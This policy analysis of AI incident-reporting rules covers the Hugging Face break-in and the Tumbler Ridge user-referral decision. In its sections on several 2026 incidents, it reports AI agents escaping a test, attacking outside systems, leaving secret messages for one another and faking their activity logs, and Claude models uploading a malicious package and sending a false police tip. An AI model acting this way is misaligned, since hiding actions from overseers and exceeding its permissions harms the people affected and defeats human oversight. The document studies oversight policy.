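A low trigger could send an agency more reports than it can read. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI offers one clue to the likely number. According to the complaint, as reported in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported 80 such cases a year, the agency would get 400 reports. European financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in the first year of their new rules, so 400 should be manageable for an agency with trained staff.

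Misuse is different because there are so many conversations. If software checked a billion conversations a month and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 as help with a weapon, it would produce 10,000 false alarms. A reporting rule for misuse therefore needs to have a person check each flagged case before the developer reports it.

A leaked report could also do damage by revealing trade secrets or a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The California and New York laws reduce this risk by exempting incident reports from public records requests. But secrecy means that other companies with the same flaw may not hear about it, so *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that governments should be able to warn them.

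Developers may also fear that officials will use a report against them. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the lawsuit against OpenAI, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That count came from OpenAI. Bonta may be right to sue, but other developers now have a reason to look less hard for incidents or define them more narrowly.

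Penalties can instead cause defensive reporting, in which a company reports almost everything to protect itself. A large developer that fails to report an incident in California faces a fine of up to $1 million. Suppose a report costs $5,000 to prepare, and the state discovers every failure to report and imposes the maximum fine. The developer would then save money on average by reporting any event with more than a 0.5% chance of qualifying, and most of its reports could be needless. If the state discovered only one failure in 20, the threshold would rise to 10%. If each report also cost the developer $500,000 in bad publicity, the threshold would be about 50% even with certain discovery. Confidentiality would prevent that publicity, so it affects how much developers report as strongly as the size of the fine does.

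Arnold and Llerena would combine lower reporting thresholds with more relaxed deadlines. Few incidents need an immediate response from the police, and staff who are still containing a problem should not have to write a long report. For urgent cases, they suggest a short notice first and details later. For the rest, developers could report periodically, and agencies could let them combine and anonymise cases.

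California already requires large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York will do so from January 2027. This duty applies whether or not harm has occurred. But Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, a developer can avoid having bad news to report by assessing less, so they want minimum standards for the assessments.

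### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dates below come mainly from Mission Local and Fortune (2026). The report about Modal Labs is from Reuters, as listed by the AI Incident Database.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| June and July | Agents in an internal test use a software flaw to reach the internet |
| July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face |
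| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | Reuters reports that the attack also affected a customer of a second company, Modal Labs |
| 10 August | A California official says the attack did not meet the reporting threshold |
| Late August | Outside investigators publish their findings |

Arnold and Llerena explain why the state laws arguably did not apply. Nobody was injured, so only the deception trigger could have applied. In July it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. The attack happened during an evaluation, although not one designed to provoke deception. It was hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

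Investigators led by the evaluator METR later found some of the missing evidence. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception, but the state official had spoken earlier that month. A trigger that depends on an investigation's findings cannot give officials an early warning. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of a report is to obtain such information, so a law should not require a developer to have it before reporting.

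The table applies each rule to the attack. The dates assume that the reporting period began on 16 July, when Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. If OpenAI knew earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier too.

| Rule | Would it require a report or escalation? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | 31 July, if it had applied |
| New York's RAISE Act, if already in force | Probably not, since the triggers are the same | 19 July, if it had applied |
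| EU code of practice | Arguably, as a serious security breach | 21 July |
| Apollo's proposal | Yes, if OpenAI had claimed that it could contain its models during tests | 17 July |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Yes, because OpenAI lost control of its agents | None set |

OpenAI's voluntary announcement on 21 July would have met California's 15-day deadline. A shorter deadline would have brought a report forward by a few days at most, if the deadline ran from 16 July. The choice of trigger matters more, because it determines whether the government gets a report at all.

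Apollo's proposal has a gap here because it covers models only after public release, and one of OpenAI's two models was still unreleased. Ortega notes, however, that developers could also write national security cases for internal use. The incident does not fit clearly into one of the Institute for Security and Technology's levels. The agents were in a test, which suggests level 1, but they concealed their actions and harmed another company, which suggests level 4.

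A report in May could have given much more lead time, roughly two months before the attack, but it would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had the information and went on testing. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives and may pass them to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a test. It is also hard to judge how clear the warning was in May, because OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded to what it knew.

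On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", this would allow a report before any harm occurs. The legislative session was in its last days, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time. In September the governor signed two laws on independent AI auditors, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws do not change the incident triggers.

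The state's lawsuit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. A court may eventually decide who is right, but a lawsuit filed four months after the attack cannot replace an early report.

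### The Claude incidents and the Philadelphia tip

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic first disclosed that a Claude model had broken into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. By 9 September it had disclosed four such break-ins. The timing suggests that one company's public disclosure may encourage others to check their own records or disclose their own incidents, which a confidential report to a state agency would not do.

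Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic called this behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it. California's deception trigger would therefore not apply, however dangerous the package was. A law meant to catch loss of control before it causes injury has to cover models that do damage openly as well as those that deceive their developers.

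Other incidents took longer to become public. Mission Local notes that in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

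One of those actions was a false alarm. In July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. They learned where it had come from about two months later, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*.

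None of the state triggers would have required a report, and a national agency would have had little use for one. The police did need to know, because a detective who believed the tip could have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. Telling them would have taken Anthropic one email. A developer can therefore set a much lower threshold for telling the people its model has affected than for notifying a regulator.

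A strict deadline might not have helped much. All the reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so if Anthropic took most of the two months to notice the tip, the warning would have come very late even under a 24-hour rule. Daily checks of what its models were sending to outside websites could have caught the tip early enough for the police to disregard it.

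## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

When an AI company reports a user, the police may question or arrest someone who never intended any harm, whereas most of the consequences of reporting its own model's mistakes fall on the company. The company has to predict what a person will do from what they have typed, and people also write about violence in fiction, in anger or because they are following the news.

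### The Tumbler Ridge decision

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over messages about gun violence but had not told the police.

OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user to the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". About a dozen employees discussed one user's account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided the case did not meet the threshold.

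O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers what became public later.

| Date | Event | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the account, staff review it and OpenAI bans it | The user had described gun violence over several days, but reviewers found no credible and imminent plan |
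| After the ban | The user opens a second account | OpenAI had not connected it to the banned user, and has not said whether its software flagged it |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack | OpenAI finds the second account after the shooter's name becomes public, and tells the police |
| 26 February | OpenAI says it would refer the first account under its current criteria | How the case had ended |
| 24 September | The magazine Mother Jones describes the contents of both accounts | OpenAI declines to answer the magazine's questions |

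The details from September can make the June decision look easier than it was. Mark Follman, the journalist who read much of the chat history, found long fantasies about mass killings, and advice from ChatGPT on how to avoid another flag. That advice was in the second account, and the last messages, about when school shootings happen, were sent on the day of the attack. Staff could not have seen either in June 2025.

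Another case shows how hard it is to tell such users apart. Mint, an Indian newspaper, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI staff also debated whether to report a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates. He uploaded a map of his school, pictures of students he imagined killing and photos of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him either, and employees knew of no violence by him since. The threshold should be judged by cases like his as well as by the one that ended in a massacre.

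A fairer test would give reviewers a mixture of old cases without telling them what happened next. Messages that OpenAI has already flagged could provide the material. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

The June decision can be criticized without hindsight. The threshold required the danger to be imminent as well as credible. Waiting for a danger to become imminent makes sense if the company can keep watching, because later messages may show whether it is. But OpenAI cut off that evidence by closing the account, and its system for detecting banned users who return missed the user's second account. The decision should therefore have depended on how credible the danger already was.

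### OpenAI's review process and newer criteria

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes a process with four steps:

1. Automated tools scan conversations and behaviour for signs of danger.
2. Trained staff read what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation under structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
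4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI has hardly changed the wording of its threshold, but it now accepts weaker evidence that a case meets it. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the case to qualify. O'Leary wrote that the company made this change some months before February 2026.

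Flexible criteria can catch a user who never states a plan, but outsiders cannot tell how much lower the threshold now is. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria or a probability at which it calls the police. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon asked for more clarity about how the company applies its thresholds.

### What the referral counts leave out

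OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to unnamed sources in the report that Mint relays. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. The more flexible criteria probably explain part of the rise, but the number of users, the detection software and what people write may also have changed.

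Neither count gives a false alarm ratio. If 50 of 200 referred users had been about to attack someone, 75% of the referrals would be false alarms. If only two had been, the ratio would be 99%. The counts are even less useful for estimating misses, because an attacker whom OpenAI never referred is not among the 200.

| To calculate | OpenAI would need to know |
|---|---|
| False alarm ratio | What the police found after each referral |
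| Miss rate | How many attackers had used ChatGPT, and how many of them it had referred beforehand |
| False alarm rate | How many harmless users it has, and how many of them it referred |
| Detection delay | The time from the first alarming message to the referral |

Police can supply some of this, for instance by checking attackers' phones for chatbot accounts. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

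OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation for the first half of 2026 but no figure for violence. Reports about illegal images are easier to judge because a reviewer can see the offence and doesn't have to predict one.

### What happened after some referrals

The public knows the outcome of only a few cases. The table draws on Rijo's article and on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

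| Company and place | What the user allegedly wrote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Florida | Talked about killing his ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| OpenAI, Brazil | Discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic tag; he denies guilt |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Threatened the company's chief executive and claimed to have bought a rifle | No arrest or charge |
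| Anthropic, Florida | Threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office, then mentioned a new gun | Arrest and a felony charge |

OpenAI also told the police about a Tennessee student who seemed to be planning a school shooting. San Antonio police arrested a 22-year-old man after the FBI alerted them to questions in an Anthropic chat about shooting at a primary school. Tom's Hardware does not report who alerted the FBI.

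OpenAI cites the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The man's lawyer objects that the company gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it is harder to tell whether the chatbot encouraged him or whether the exchange was written as fiction.

An arrest or conviction doesn't prove that an attack was coming. Florida's law makes a written threat of this kind a crime, so someone can plead guilty without having planned an attack. The San Francisco user said he had been joking, and the Florida woman said she used Claude as a diary. If both were telling the truth, the referrals were false alarms, although the police may still have been right to check. Known cases are also a biased sample, because an arrest is more likely to reach the news than a visit that finds nothing.

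The San Francisco case also involved a delay that no alert threshold explains, during which someone with a rifle could have acted on the threat. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) reports that the user made the threat on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday.

Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users to the police. The company's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergencies, a danger of death or serious physical injury. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse might meet the first standard but not the second. The report on government requests does not count the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

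### A base-rate example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year. With a high threshold, the company reports only users who describe a specific plan. With a lower one, it also reports users who dwell on violence without naming a target or date.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers referred | 20% | 60% |
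| Share of harmless users referred | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Attackers referred | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmless users referred for each attacker | 50 | 333 |

Lowering the threshold catches four more attackers and refers 1,900 more harmless users, or 475 for each additional attacker. If a referral prevents the attack half the time, the change is worth making when an attack is more than 950 times as bad as a needless referral.

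Many people would accept that exchange if a needless referral led only to an awkward conversation with a police officer, but some visits go badly wrong. If one needless referral in 1,000 led to a death, the additional 1,900 would cause about two deaths, while catching four more attackers would prevent two attacks. The lower threshold would still save lives if each of those attacks would have killed several people, but by a much smaller margin than one might expect from the figure of 950.

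The answer also depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows in advance. If there were only one among the 100 million users, the lower threshold would refer more than 3,000 harmless people for each attacker it caught.

### The case for referring earlier

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may have evidence the company lacks. Officers had been to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Before the attack, nobody had both this history and the shooter's messages, which OpenAI held.

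In the hypothetical example, about 0.3% of the users referred under the lower threshold are attackers. Suppose the police find that one referred user has a record 50 times as common among attackers as among harmless users. The probability that this user is an attacker rises to about 13%. The police could therefore run a second stage of screening after the company's, checking records first and visiting only the users whose records add to the concern. Most harmless users would then never learn of the referral.

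A referral from OpenAI in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act, but it might still have failed. The police already knew of serious problems in the home, and months could have passed without anything that justified an arrest. It is therefore wrong to assume that a referral would have prevented all eight deaths, but even a modest chance of preventing them matters a great deal.

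### The case against

OpenAI's legal team argued for giving users more privacy, while its investigators wanted to refer far more cases to the police. The company pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families. The harm is greater for some people. Someone in a mental health crisis may react badly to armed officers, and someone who is arrested can lose their job even if prosecutors later drop the case.

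Finding dangerous users means examining everyone's conversations, so privacy suffers before anyone calls the police. Geist (2026) argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that chatbot conversations resemble private messages more than social media posts. An earlier Canadian bill deliberately exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. OpenAI already scans users' conversations, so lowering its reporting threshold would mainly increase the number that reach the police. A legal duty to find and report dangerous users would go further, because it could prevent any company from offering an unmonitored chatbot.

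Users may also stop admitting to violent thoughts if they expect the police to read what they write. Without such admissions, the chatbot may be unable to calm the situation or suggest help, and the company may not notice the danger. In the example above, suppose that news of the lower threshold led two thirds of the attackers it would have caught to keep their thoughts to themselves. The lower threshold would then catch two attackers, no more than the strict one did, and could still refer up to 2,000 harmless people. The size of this effect is unknown, and it would probably be smaller for impulsive users than for careful planners.

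### Steps short of calling the police

When the evidence is weaker, a company can take steps that do less harm if the company is wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

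Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents when it bans a teenager for violating its rules on violence. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes a short alert that leads to a longer explanation. A parent may know whether the messages were a joke, and can lock up guns or find a counsellor without creating a police record. A false alarm usually leads to a difficult family conversation, so the threshold for telling a parent can be much lower than the threshold for telling the police.

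Alerting a parent works only if the parent has linked their account to the teenager's, and it can be dangerous if the parent is a possible victim. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother was among the first to die. A company that sees threats against a parent may need to call the police first. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support, but someone planning an attack has little reason to choose one.

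Human review can also come sooner. A California bill described in an analysis for the State Assembly would make a companion chatbot stop responding to a user who twice within 72 hours expressed an intention to harm themselves or others. The conversation could resume only after a human moderator had reviewed it and decided what to do.

### Lawsuits and new laws

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to a news report republished by the law firm Edelson. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia also sued later in September. Altman had apologised in April for not alerting the police.

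One of the April suits claims that OpenAI's leaders already knew people had used ChatGPT to plan violence, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). If so, they had reason to take the next warning more seriously. But a handful of earlier cases among hundreds of millions of users is still a very low base rate.

The lawsuits could also lead companies to report users defensively, since they have less to fear from reporting a harmless user, who may never find out who sent the police or may not be able to afford to sue.

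Under Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The bill would not directly require companies to report dangerous users. If a user expressed an intention to hurt someone, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human support. Companies would also have to describe any procedures for alerting the police and disclose how often they alert them, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026).

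The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reports that officials had estimated the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. On that schedule, the guidelines might not arrive until about the end of 2028.

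New U.S. state laws on chatbots focus on transparency and safety procedures, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (April 2026). California requires companion chatbots to have procedures for mental health crises. From July 2027, their operators must report annually how often they refer users to crisis services, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*.

Canada's proposed regulator could calculate a false alarm ratio from the companies' counts of police referrals if it also collected anonymous reports from the police on what they found.
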